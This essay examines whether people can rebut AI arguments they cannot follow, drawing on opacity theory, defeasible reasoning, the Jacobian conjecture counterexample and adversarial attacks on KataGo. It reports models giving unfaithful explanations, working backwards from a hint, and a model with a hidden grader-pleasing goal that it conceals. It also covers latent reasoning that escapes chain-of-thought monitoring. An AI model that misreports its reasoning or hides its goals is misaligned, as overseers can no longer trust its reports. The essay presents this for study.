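# Can people contest an AI argument they cannot follow?

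## What makes an AI argument opaque

An AI argument is a set of reasons that an AI system offers, or relies on, to support a conclusion. Examples include a chatbot's explanation of why it recommends a drug dose and a mathematical proof that a program outputs. An argument is opaque when the people who must decide whether to accept it cannot follow it. This can happen for different reasons, and what people can do about an opaque argument depends on why they cannot follow it.

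### How a language model reaches an answer

Most AI arguments come from language models, programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers train these models on large amounts of text, and the models learn their own methods during training instead of following methods written by hand. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly as sentences.

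Many models also write out some working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles the notes a person might make while solving a problem, and it improves results on hard questions. Developers mostly don't grade it. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, they reward the model for a good final answer, so training shapes the working only through its contribution to that answer. This doesn't guarantee that the working is complete or clear. The model then gives its answer, often with a justification for the user. A single reply can therefore involve activations, a chain of thought and a justification, and these may not match.

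An overseer is the person or institution that must accept, reject or act on what an AI system outputs. Overseers judge arguments during training, when people or other models score a model's answers and the scores shape its later behaviour. If they give high marks to persuasive but unsound arguments, the model will produce more of them. Overseers also judge arguments after release. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the overseer is then often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A mistake at this stage can have serious consequences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where AI systems may work alone on open-ended tasks.

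### Premises, steps and conclusion

An argument has premises, steps that should each follow from what came before, and a conclusion. Suppose a model advises a doctor not to prescribe two drugs together. Its premises are that the patient already takes the first drug and that this drug slows the breakdown of the second. The step is that the second drug would build up in the patient's blood, and the conclusion is the advice not to combine them.

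A bad argument can have a true conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models had written to 79 hard physics questions. They recorded whether each final answer was right and, separately, where the first false step came. Of the solutions, 130 had the right answer and no errors in the working, 83 had the wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through a false step. They then asked eight models, one of which had written some of the solutions, to look for errors with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer helped the models catch errors in solutions that ended wrongly, but gave no detectable help with the 24 that reached the right answer through a false step.

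These solutions were short enough to read and used ordinary physics, so they were not opaque in any strong sense. But when physicists and a separate AI review both named a first false step, they picked the same one only about half the time. Even a readable argument can be hard to judge, and opacity adds to the difficulty.

### Four kinds of opacity

An AI argument can be opaque because it has **too many steps** for anyone to have time to check, even if a person could judge each one. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference organiser who receives a long schedule from a model, along with an assurance that it contains no conflicts. Comparing two entries is easy, but checking every speaker and every room takes much longer. Philosophers met the same problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ.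 Their proof relied on a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations, which nobody could do by hand in a reasonable time. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, recounts that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof "unsurveyable" for that reason.

**Concepts people lack.** Even a short argument can be opaque if people don't know what its terms mean. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how psychiatrists choose the features that a program should measure in a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex. A neural network can construct its own features instead, and these may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a name for. An argument using such a feature might run: "feature 212 is high, and patients with a high feature 212 tend to relapse, so this patient will probably relapse".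 A doctor can follow the two premises and the single step without knowing what feature 212 measures. Ratti notes that networks sometimes sort medical images by non-medical information contained in them, and a doctor who cannot tell what the feature measures cannot rule this out.

Chess grandmasters can replay every move that a top engine recommends and still not see why the moves are good. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, expects AI systems to produce similarly opaque scientific results, in concepts that do not map onto human ones. The comparison is limited because an engine's wins are evidence that its moves are good, and a new scientific theory may have no comparable record.

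An AI argument can be opaque because some of its reasoning was never written down. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, Claude answers "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic examined the activations behind this answer and found a representation of the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which then connected to the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had relied on an intermediate step that did not appear in its output.

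Anyone can reconstruct the missing step about Texas, but the same gap is more serious when the unwritten part is long or unfamiliar. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes some newer designs that carry out their extended reasoning in activations, known as latent reasoning, and leave no chain of thought to inspect. Conventional models may also be moving toward unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better-trained base models to better reasoning without written steps.

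**An AI's explanation may not match its reasoning.** Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's researchers found that it uses parallel paths. One estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

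Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. The unfaithful account of the sum is harmless. Anthropic also gave Claude a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, and a hint about the answer. In some cases Claude worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it.

A careful reader may notice that a step is missing, but has no reason to look for the gap when an unfaithful explanation fills it with something plausible. An argument can also be opaque in several ways at once. For example, a very long proof might use unfamiliar concepts and come with a summary that misdescribes how the model found it.

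### Humphreys's definition

The standard philosophical account of opacity predates language models and comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), which discusses programs that calculate how a physical system will behave. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys held that computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

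To apply this to an AI argument, one has to decide whether the process is the argument as written or the computation that led to the answer. The two forms of the definition then cover the four kinds as follows.

| Kind of opacity | Epistemically opaque? | Essentially opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many steps | Yes, to anyone who has not been through them all | Yes, if no person or group could get through them |
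| Concepts people lack | Yes, until the reader learns the concepts | Only if no human being could learn them |
| Reasoning never written down | Yes | The full computation is; its main steps may be recoverable |
| Explanation that does not match the reasoning | The computation is; the written explanation need not be | The full computation is; its main steps may be recoverable |

Length fits Humphreys's original idea best. He later discussed unfamiliar concepts under the name "representational opacity". Ratti reports that he meant that a neural network builds its own representations, which people may be unable to translate into their own terms. Humphreys drew the pessimistic conclusion that machine learning pushes human scientists out of the loop. Ratti disagrees, arguing that scientists keep meaningful control over other parts of the system.

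Beisbart objects that Humphreys never settles what counts as a relevant element, and that the definition has problems whether the elements are large or small. If a ten-thousand-line proof is divided into ten large parts, a reader may well know what each part establishes, so the proof no longer seems opaque, but if it is divided into single lines, it is doubtful that every line is relevant. Beisbart restates an earlier proposal by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek that avoids this problem. On their proposal, a process of justification is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand, and they cannot check all of a very long calculation by hand however it is divided.

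Beisbart still finds the repaired version too narrow. He considers a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. The difference matters for AI arguments because a person might confirm every line of a proof and have no idea why the theorem is true. The proof is transparent to them if being able to check it is enough, but much of it remains opaque if they must also understand it.

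### Opaque to whom, and with what help

Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent and a time. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity therefore comes in degrees. A process that is opaque to someone today may be clear to them next year, once they have learned more, and may already be clear to a colleague. On this view, essential opacity is the special case in which some opacity remains however much the person learns.

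Lack of time can also make an argument opaque. Suppose a proof has 100,000 lines and a competent reader needs one minute for each. Reading it would take about 1,670 hours, or some ten months of full-time work, so the proof is opaque to an official who must decide by Friday. A team of fifty could read it in a working week, but no member would have followed the whole proof. Humphreys wanted philosophers to ask what people can do in practice, and he called it "a philosophical fantasy" to suppose that people could in principle work out a simulation without computers. His standard is the right one for an overseer with a deadline, even if a single patient reader could in principle finish the proof.

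How opaque an argument is also depends on the tools people have for inspecting it. When Tymoczko complained that nobody could survey the four-colour proof, the philosopher Paul Teller answered that mathematicians *had* surveyed every configuration, with the help of a computer. His answer is good only if people can trust the computer, and the same condition applies to any tool for inspecting an AI system. Anthropic's method revealed the hidden step about Texas, but it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and in 2025 a person needed a few hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

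Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in machine learning does not come from the limits of the people who use it. Unwritten reasoning gives this view some support, because even an expert cannot read steps that a model did not record. But better instruments would still help the expert, so even this opacity depends on the tools people have.

### The text and the mechanism

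The text of an argument can be transparent and sound even when the mechanism that produced it is opaque. If a model asked to factor 8,051 answers 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, without knowing how the model found it. Similarly, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a valid proof that the sum is 95, even though it is a false description of what happened inside the model.

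Because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, Zhang and colleagues ask only whether a person can check the explanation's content. Their goal, which they call "verifiability without transparency," is for a user to decide whether to accept a claim by testing its consequences or supporting steps, without seeing inside the model.

Readers can judge an argument from its text alone only if the text contains the whole argument, and often it does not. Sometimes a premise depends on the model's account of what it did. In some cases where Claude's answer said it had calculated the cosine of a large number, Anthropic's researchers found no evidence of the calculation with their tools. A reader with a calculator can check the figure independently, but a reader without one is relying on how the model produced it, whether they realise it or not.

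The mechanism also affects what the text leaves out. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude that had learned a hidden goal, to please the automated graders used in training by appealing to their biases. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, though its activations contained traces of it. A system like that could write a recommendation in which each sentence is true and each step valid, but select the facts to serve its goal. Checking the sentences one by one would not expose the omission. A reader would need to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, or have some evidence about the system itself.

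Sometimes the argument is about the mechanism. If an AI agent deletes a company's files and an investigator asks why, the answer is useful only if it is faithful. Unlike the unfaithful explanation of the sum, an unfaithful answer here cannot be sound, because its conclusion is a claim about what happened inside the system.

A person who doubts an AI argument can object to its conclusion, to a premise, or to the link between the reasons and the conclusion. If the argument runs to a million readable lines, they can challenge any line they reach. Which of these objections can they still make if the argument uses concepts they don't have, if the AI gives no written reasoning, or if the written reasoning played no part in producing the answer?

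## Kinds of rebuttal and what each requires one to understand

How much an objector must understand depends on what they are objecting to. A person can have good evidence against a conclusion without having read the argument for it, but objecting to a particular step usually requires understanding some of it. Philosophers and computer scientists have classified objections in a way that makes these requirements fairly exact.

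### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock studied reasons that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. His *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Its appearance is a good reason to believe it is grey, but perception is fallible, so further information could take that reason away. Philosophers call such a reason defeasible and the information that defeats it a defeater.

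Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion, and it need not be evidence against the conclusion. Suppose someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The way it looks is now weak evidence of its real colour, since white things also look red under a red lamp. But red things look red there too, so the lamp is not evidence against the object being red. A friend's report that the object looked white in daylight would be a rebutting defeater.

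Pollock's term "rebutting" is narrower than the everyday word "rebuttal", which covers any objection that removes the reason to accept an argument, including an undercutting defeater.

Many people accept an AI system's advice because the system has usually been right. They can lose that reason without learning anything about the subject. If a doctor discovers that the system read another patient's file, the doctor no longer has a reason to follow its advice, although the advice may happen to be correct.

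Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know for an undercutting defeater to work. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, discusses Scott Sturgeon's view that it works only if the person also has a belief about what the original belief is based on. On that view, news of the wrong file matters to the doctor only if the doctor thinks the advice was based on the file. Casullo rejects this view and defends Pollock's. Either way, when a system's reasoning is hidden, overseers may not know whether its advice depended on the thing that went wrong.

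### Attacks on a premise, an inference or a conclusion

Computer scientists have built formal models of how arguments and objections interact. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed one that leaves out the content of the arguments. It represents each argument as a point and each objection as an arrow from one argument to another. A set of arguments is defensible if its members don't attack each other and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument.

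Dung's model does not show which part of an argument an objection targets. Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil added this detail in their ASPIC+ framework, where an argument runs from premises through inference rules to a conclusion, and an objector can attack any of the three. For example, each attack would target a different part of the argument that two drugs should not be combined because the first slows the breakdown of the second.

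A nurse could dispute a premise by pointing out that the patient stopped taking the first drug last month. The nurse must understand that premise and know that the advice relies on it, but doesn't need to know how one drug slows the breakdown of another.

Attacking the inference takes more knowledge. A pharmacist might accept both premises but object that the evidence linking them to the conclusion comes from patients who took the second drug as a tablet, whereas this patient would receive it by injection. The objection shows that the evidence does not cover this case, not that the combination is safe. To raise it, the pharmacist had to recognize the unstated assumption that evidence from tablets also applies to injections.

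A hospital statistician could attack the conclusion by producing the records of several hundred similar patients who took both drugs without harm. The statistician must understand the advice and what would count as harm, but can ignore the argument.

Modgil and Prakken add that an attack on a premise or a conclusion fails if the argument under attack is stronger than the objection, while an attack on an inference succeeds whatever the relative strengths. This matters when an AI system is more reliable than the people overseeing it. If the system is right 99 times in 100, a doctor's hunch that its advice is wrong is too weak to defeat that advice. But if the doctor discovers that the system read the wrong file, the system's record no longer applies, so the objection doesn't have to outweigh it.

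An objection can also fail because someone answers it. The *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2025) sets out Pollock's rule that an argument stands only if every argument that would defeat it is itself defeated. If the statistician's records turn out to cover only low doses, the objection fails and the advice stands again. An AI system can supply such answers quickly, and people may be no more able to follow them than the original argument.

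Under Pollock's rules, an objector can also remove the reason to accept an AI argument without proving it wrong, by producing an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. Each argument then defeats the other, and it is consistent to treat either one as the winner. Pollock counts a conclusion as warranted only if it is undefeated on *every* consistent way of deciding the matter, so neither conclusion is warranted.

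### The case against contestability

An argument is contestable if people can raise an objection to it that would succeed if the argument were wrong and fail if it were right. There is a simple case for thinking that opaque AI arguments are not contestable:

1. To rebut an argument, a person must show that it has a false premise or an invalid step.
2. To show that, the person must follow the argument.
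3. People cannot follow some AI arguments.
4. So people cannot rebut those arguments.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The classification of attacks already casts doubt on premise 1, since the statistician in the drug example never looked at the system's premises or the step from them to its conclusion. Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof is supposed to leave no room for contrary evidence.

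### Refuting a proof without reading it

In Modgil and Prakken's framework, nobody can attack a strictly deductive step, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. One can therefore object to a valid mathematical proof only by disputing an axiom. But a person who receives ten thousand pages from an AI system can still question whether the text is a valid proof, because their reason for believing that it is, perhaps the system's record or an expert's opinion, is defeasible.

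The Jacobian conjecture shows how such a reason can be defeated. It concerns maps that use polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying variables and numbers, to turn one list of *n* complex numbers into another of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity that is nonzero at a point if the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also made from polynomials. One map that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it.

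Levent Alpöge announced such a map in July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* to these three:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
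- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. The map is not reversible, because it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the first, (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing *x* or *y* vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second, (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. Then f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4; f₂ is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, which is 0; and f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Confirming the determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine.

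Suppose an AI system had published a very long proof of the conjecture in three dimensions a week before the map appeared. Once the map was out, anyone able to do this calculation could have known, without reading the proof, that it contained an error. The same holds in every higher dimension because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains.

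The refutation did not depend on understanding why the map works, either. In an entry dated July 20, Ramos and colleagues checked the refutation in Isabelle, software that verifies every step of a formal proof. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates a geometric explanation of the map, using the tangent lines of a curve, to July 23.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that the counterexample shows that any such proof has a false premise or an invalid step, since otherwise its conclusion would be true. That is correct, but to "show that an argument has a fault" can mean either to point to the fault or to establish that there is one somewhere. Premise 1 is false under the first meaning, and premise 2 is false under the second, because a person can establish that a fault exists without following the argument.

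Counterexamples exist only for false conclusions, so they cannot expose a bad argument for a true one. They can also be very hard to find. Mathematicians worked on the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years before this counterexample appeared. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "extremely quick" but points out that more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant had to cancel, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

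The two-dimensional case remains open, and an objector to a claimed proof has to find a flaw in the proof itself because no counterexample is known. In *lectures on Jacobian conjecture* (2004), Agol passed on an announcement that the conjecture in the plane "is solved". A January 2006 comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* reports that the proof had a flaw, which its author was still trying to repair. Any counterexample in the plane would have to be complicated, since Gao notes that an earlier result rules out every polynomial map of degree 100 or less.

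### Beating Go programs that people cannot outplay

People have also rebutted the judgements of programs that play the board game Go far better than they do. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source program, combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play. A person who asks why KataGo prefers a move gets a list of continuations and a probability of winning, which may not explain much.

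In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but this one learned only from games against KataGo, and it could use KataGo's network to predict replies while planning its moves. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

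The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, well above the superhuman level. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and fell too late to save the ring, often one move before the ring was lost. The attacker was otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs could beat it.

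A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including when the bot was given nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other people then used the strategy against several more programs.

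KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from such positions. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, but training it further restored much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and in the other they replaced KataGo's network with a different design, a vision transformer.

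| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
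| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, 2024 | Final-round ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks already known but failed against newly trained ones, though some made attacks harder. One newly trained attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096.

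The defences also made KataGo harder for people to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the same expert's games against the December 2023 network. In March 2024 the expert won with the ringless attack when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. A ring attack succeeded at 512 visits in May, after more than twenty failures. In July the larger ring succeeded at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

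These results are more than two years old, and more recent evidence is thinner. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could still beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic way, according to the Chinese outlet 三言财经 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). No game records accompanied the remark. A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one. 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Many observers had expected Shin to lose even with that advantage, so the result does not suggest that people can match KataGo on equal terms by ordinary play.

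When KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99% and then loses the ring, its opponent has shown that the estimate was badly wrong. The opponent needs to know how to set the trap, but not how the network arrived at the figure. The exploit also casts doubt on KataGo's estimates in other positions that contain a ring, including ones nobody has played out. It gives little reason to doubt the estimates in ordinary positions, where the program's record is still evidence for them.

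Most AI advice is harder to test in this way. A game of Go ends with a score that both sides accept, and the researchers could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of the program. An official advised by a model on a trade treaty can sign the treaty only once, so they can't measure how often the advice fails.

### Faults that someone else finds

Wang and colleagues' expert learned the trick from another program's games, and Claude Fable helped find the Jacobian counterexample. In both cases, finding the objection was the hard part, and other people could then use it with much less effort. The same can happen with a fault inside an argument, which is another problem for premise 2.

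Suppose a conference organiser is told that a long schedule has no conflicts. If a colleague points out that one speaker is due in two rooms at ten o'clock, the organiser can compare the two entries and reject the claim. They don't need to read the rest of the schedule, know how the colleague found the clash, or trust the colleague.

A fault in a long proof can be almost as easy to confirm. Suppose a critic points to line 612,044 of a million-line argument, which divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that line 611,900 shows to be zero. A reader who knows that one can't divide by zero can confirm the fault from those two lines. The reader must also know that the conclusion depends on the faulty line, because an error in a digression would not matter. A critic who wanted to mislead could pick out a harmless slip or hide a definition that makes the line correct, so the critic has to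 supply the surrounding definitions and show how the conclusion depends on the line. Whoever prepares such an objection has to follow at least part of the argument, but someone else can decide whether to accept it.

A non-expert cannot check some faults directly. Physicists and an AI review often disagreed about the first false step in Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions. A claim that "the approximation in step 9 is too crude" may leave the overseer with two opinions and no way to choose between them. The overseer must then either trust whoever made the claim or test it through a procedure such as a debate between AI systems.

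Trust also matters when nobody reports a fault. An overseer can confirm a reported clash without trusting whoever reports it, but a reviewer's report of no faults supports the argument only if the reviewer was able to find a fault and willing to report it. A second copy of the model that wrote the argument may be neither, since it is likely to share the first copy's blind spots.

### Which objections each kind of opacity blocks

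Premise 3, that people cannot follow some AI arguments, is true, but what stops them depends on the kind of opacity. In the table, a premise or inference is open to attack if an overseer could recognise a fault in it once someone pointed it out.

| Kind of opacity | Can people attack a premise? | Can they attack an inference? | Can they attack the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can test it |
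| Concepts people lack | Sometimes, by testing it statistically | Sometimes, if its form is enough to judge it | Yes, if it uses familiar terms and they can test it |
| Reasoning never written down | Only if they can recover the premise | Only if they can recover the step | Yes, if they can test it |
| Explanation that does not match the reasoning | Yes, in the written version | Yes, in the written version | Yes, if they can test it |

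An argument with too many steps gives premise 3 the weakest support. The overseer can read each step, so a critic can point out the one that fails.

People can raise some, but not all, objections to an argument that uses concepts they don't understand. One premise of the argument about feature 212 in a brain scan was that patients with a high value tend to relapse. A doctor who doesn't know what the feature measures can still have the program score a hundred new patients, then count how many relapse. If high scorers relapse no more often than the rest, the premise is false. But the doctor still can't tell whether the feature reflects something irrelevant, and if the conclusion also uses the unfamiliar concept, the doctor may not know what would count as evidence against it.

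When a system writes down no reasoning, premise 3 is literally true, because there is no text to follow. People can still test the answer and object to the source. Undercutting objections are useful here because they can target the overseer's reason for believing the answer. For example, if an overseer trusts a system because of its good record with short contracts, that record doesn't support trusting its review of a treaty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* also lists "no reason" defeaters, which are grounds for thinking that one had no good reason for a belief to begin with. Someone who accepted an answer only because it sounded confident gains such a defeater on learning that the system sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

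People can follow the text of an unfaithful explanation, so Premise 3 is true only of the computation behind it. Evidence that the explanation is unfaithful is an undercutting defeater only for a reader who was relying on the model having done what it described, such as someone without a calculator who accepted Claude's figure for the cosine.

### The version that survives

The four-line argument does not hold for every argument that people cannot follow. A narrower version is harder to answer. On this version, people cannot rebut an AI argument they cannot follow if they cannot independently test any consequence of its conclusion, have no trusted person or system to find its faults, and have no grounds for judging its source.

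Each condition rules out one way of contesting an argument without following it. If the argument has no testable consequence, people can't refute it with a counterexample or a lost game. If they have no one who can find faults in the reasoning and whose findings they can confirm or trust, they won't learn of an error in it. And if they know nothing about how reliable the source is on questions of this kind, they have no basis for an undercutting objection.

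Suppose a model advises a government to adopt a treaty because it will reduce the risk of war in the 2070s. The model wrote down none of its reasoning, only copies of the same model can review the advice, and nobody has a record of how well such models forecast fifty years ahead. If the advice is wrong, the government has no way to show it.

Small changes to the example would give the government a way to challenge the advice. If the advice also implied that two neighbouring states would cut military spending within three years, officials could wait to see whether they did. A mistaken forecast would give officials a reason to doubt the rest of the advice, though a correct one would prove little about the 2070s. An independent model with a record of finding errors that people later confirmed would also help, as would evidence that the adviser had slanted its advice on similar questions before.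 How much of this a rebuttal needs depends on the standard it has to meet. The government may also have reason to reject the advice without finding a fault in it, such as strong prior evidence that treaties of this kind fail.

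## Whether an argument one cannot fault must be accepted

Suppose officials read a model's case for signing a treaty and find nothing wrong with it, although every similar treaty they know of has failed. How much they have learned about the treaty depends on how likely they were to notice an error if there was one. Readers of an opaque argument are usually unlikely to notice an error, so they learn little from finding none, just as someone who glances across a lawn of long grass and sees no keys can't conclude that the keys are somewhere else.

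### Rejecting a premise because of where it leads

Even a valid argument doesn't oblige its readers to accept the conclusion. Validity means that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, so a reader can reject the conclusion by giving up a premise. An ancient puzzle shows how natural this can be. A person with a full head of hair is not bald, and removing a single hair never makes someone bald. It follows that a person who loses every hair, one at a time, is still not bald. People reject that conclusion with complete confidence and infer that the argument has a fault, even if they can't explain what it is. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a Moorean response, after G. E. Moore, who told sceptics that he was more certain he was holding a pencil than he was of the premises they used to deny that he could know it.

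Probability theory supports this response. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as the claim that all the premises are true, so someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false must be at least 99% sure that some premise is false. This can be hard to maintain when there are only two premises. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 95% must give the pair, and therefore the conclusion, at least 90%. If that reader also thinks the conclusion is almost certainly false, they must revise at least one of these judgments.

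Long arguments leave more room for doubt. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9% likely to be correct. If errors occur independently, the chance that every step is correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A reader who finds no fault in any step can still reasonably think that the argument probably contains an error. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, they would need each step to be about 99.999% reliable. The 37% figure would be too low if errors tended to occur together, for example because they stemmed from one misunderstanding. An error could remove the argument as a reason to believe its conclusion, but it would not make the conclusion false.

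### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Moore's examples concern things that nobody seriously doubts. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl extends the idea to controversial beliefs in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that a person can know an argument is misleading even if they have spent a long time on it, find each step compelling and cannot find a flaw.

The book's case rests on modesty, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For many things a person knows, a clever opponent could construct a misleading counterargument that the person would be unable to fault. Since people should expect this, meeting such an argument is weak evidence against what they know. The best explanation is often that the belief is true and someone has found a sneaky argument against it. Fantl also holds that a lack of expertise can help a person keep their knowledge. Suppose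 a chatbot gives a parent who knows that smoking causes cancer a forty-page statistical argument that it doesn't. A parent with no training in statistics should not be surprised to find no mistake in it, so on Fantl's view the parent's knowledge can survive.

The reviewer agrees that knowledge sometimes survives an argument one cannot fault, but gives a different reason. The reviewer imagines being unable to fault the philosopher Graham Priest's argument that some contradictions are true. The reviewer would still know that contradictions are false, because most expert logicians do find fault with the argument, but would lose that knowledge without any idea of what the experts thought. Inexperience also gives amateurs a reason to doubt their own view, since someone who can't spot the flaws in a counterargument probably can't spot the flaws in the arguments for that view either. The reviewer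 then describes a novice and an expert who both know something and meet the same apparently flawless objection. The objection surprises the expert more, so the expert may lose the knowledge while the novice keeps it, which the reviewer finds absurd. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne, 2024) also questions whether being an amateur makes knowledge easier to keep.

The reviewer's explanation fits the parent well, because most of what people know about smoking comes from medical researchers. But it depends on experts who can assess the counterargument. If no expert can follow an AI argument either, the parent can still rely on the evidence experts already had, but not on their having found a flaw in the argument. Fantl's defence also covers only people who already know something that conflicts with the argument. An official who has no idea whether a new treaty would work has no such knowledge,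 and so can't use this defence to dismiss an argument for the treaty.

### The dogmatism paradox

If people may dismiss arguments against what they know, it seems that they need never change their minds. Saul Kripke raised this problem in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car:

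1. I know that my car is in the car park.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading.
3. So if a colleague reports seeing a car just like mine being towed away, the report is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I should disregard my colleague's report.

The same reasoning would let the owner ignore a call from the towing company, and then the empty parking space. Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before the colleague's report, the owner knows that any such report would be misleading. After hearing it, the owner may no longer know where the car is, and so may no longer know that the report is misleading. Fantl accepts that this can happen. He says that someone who heard many historians testify that George Washington was not the first US president would stop knowing that he was.

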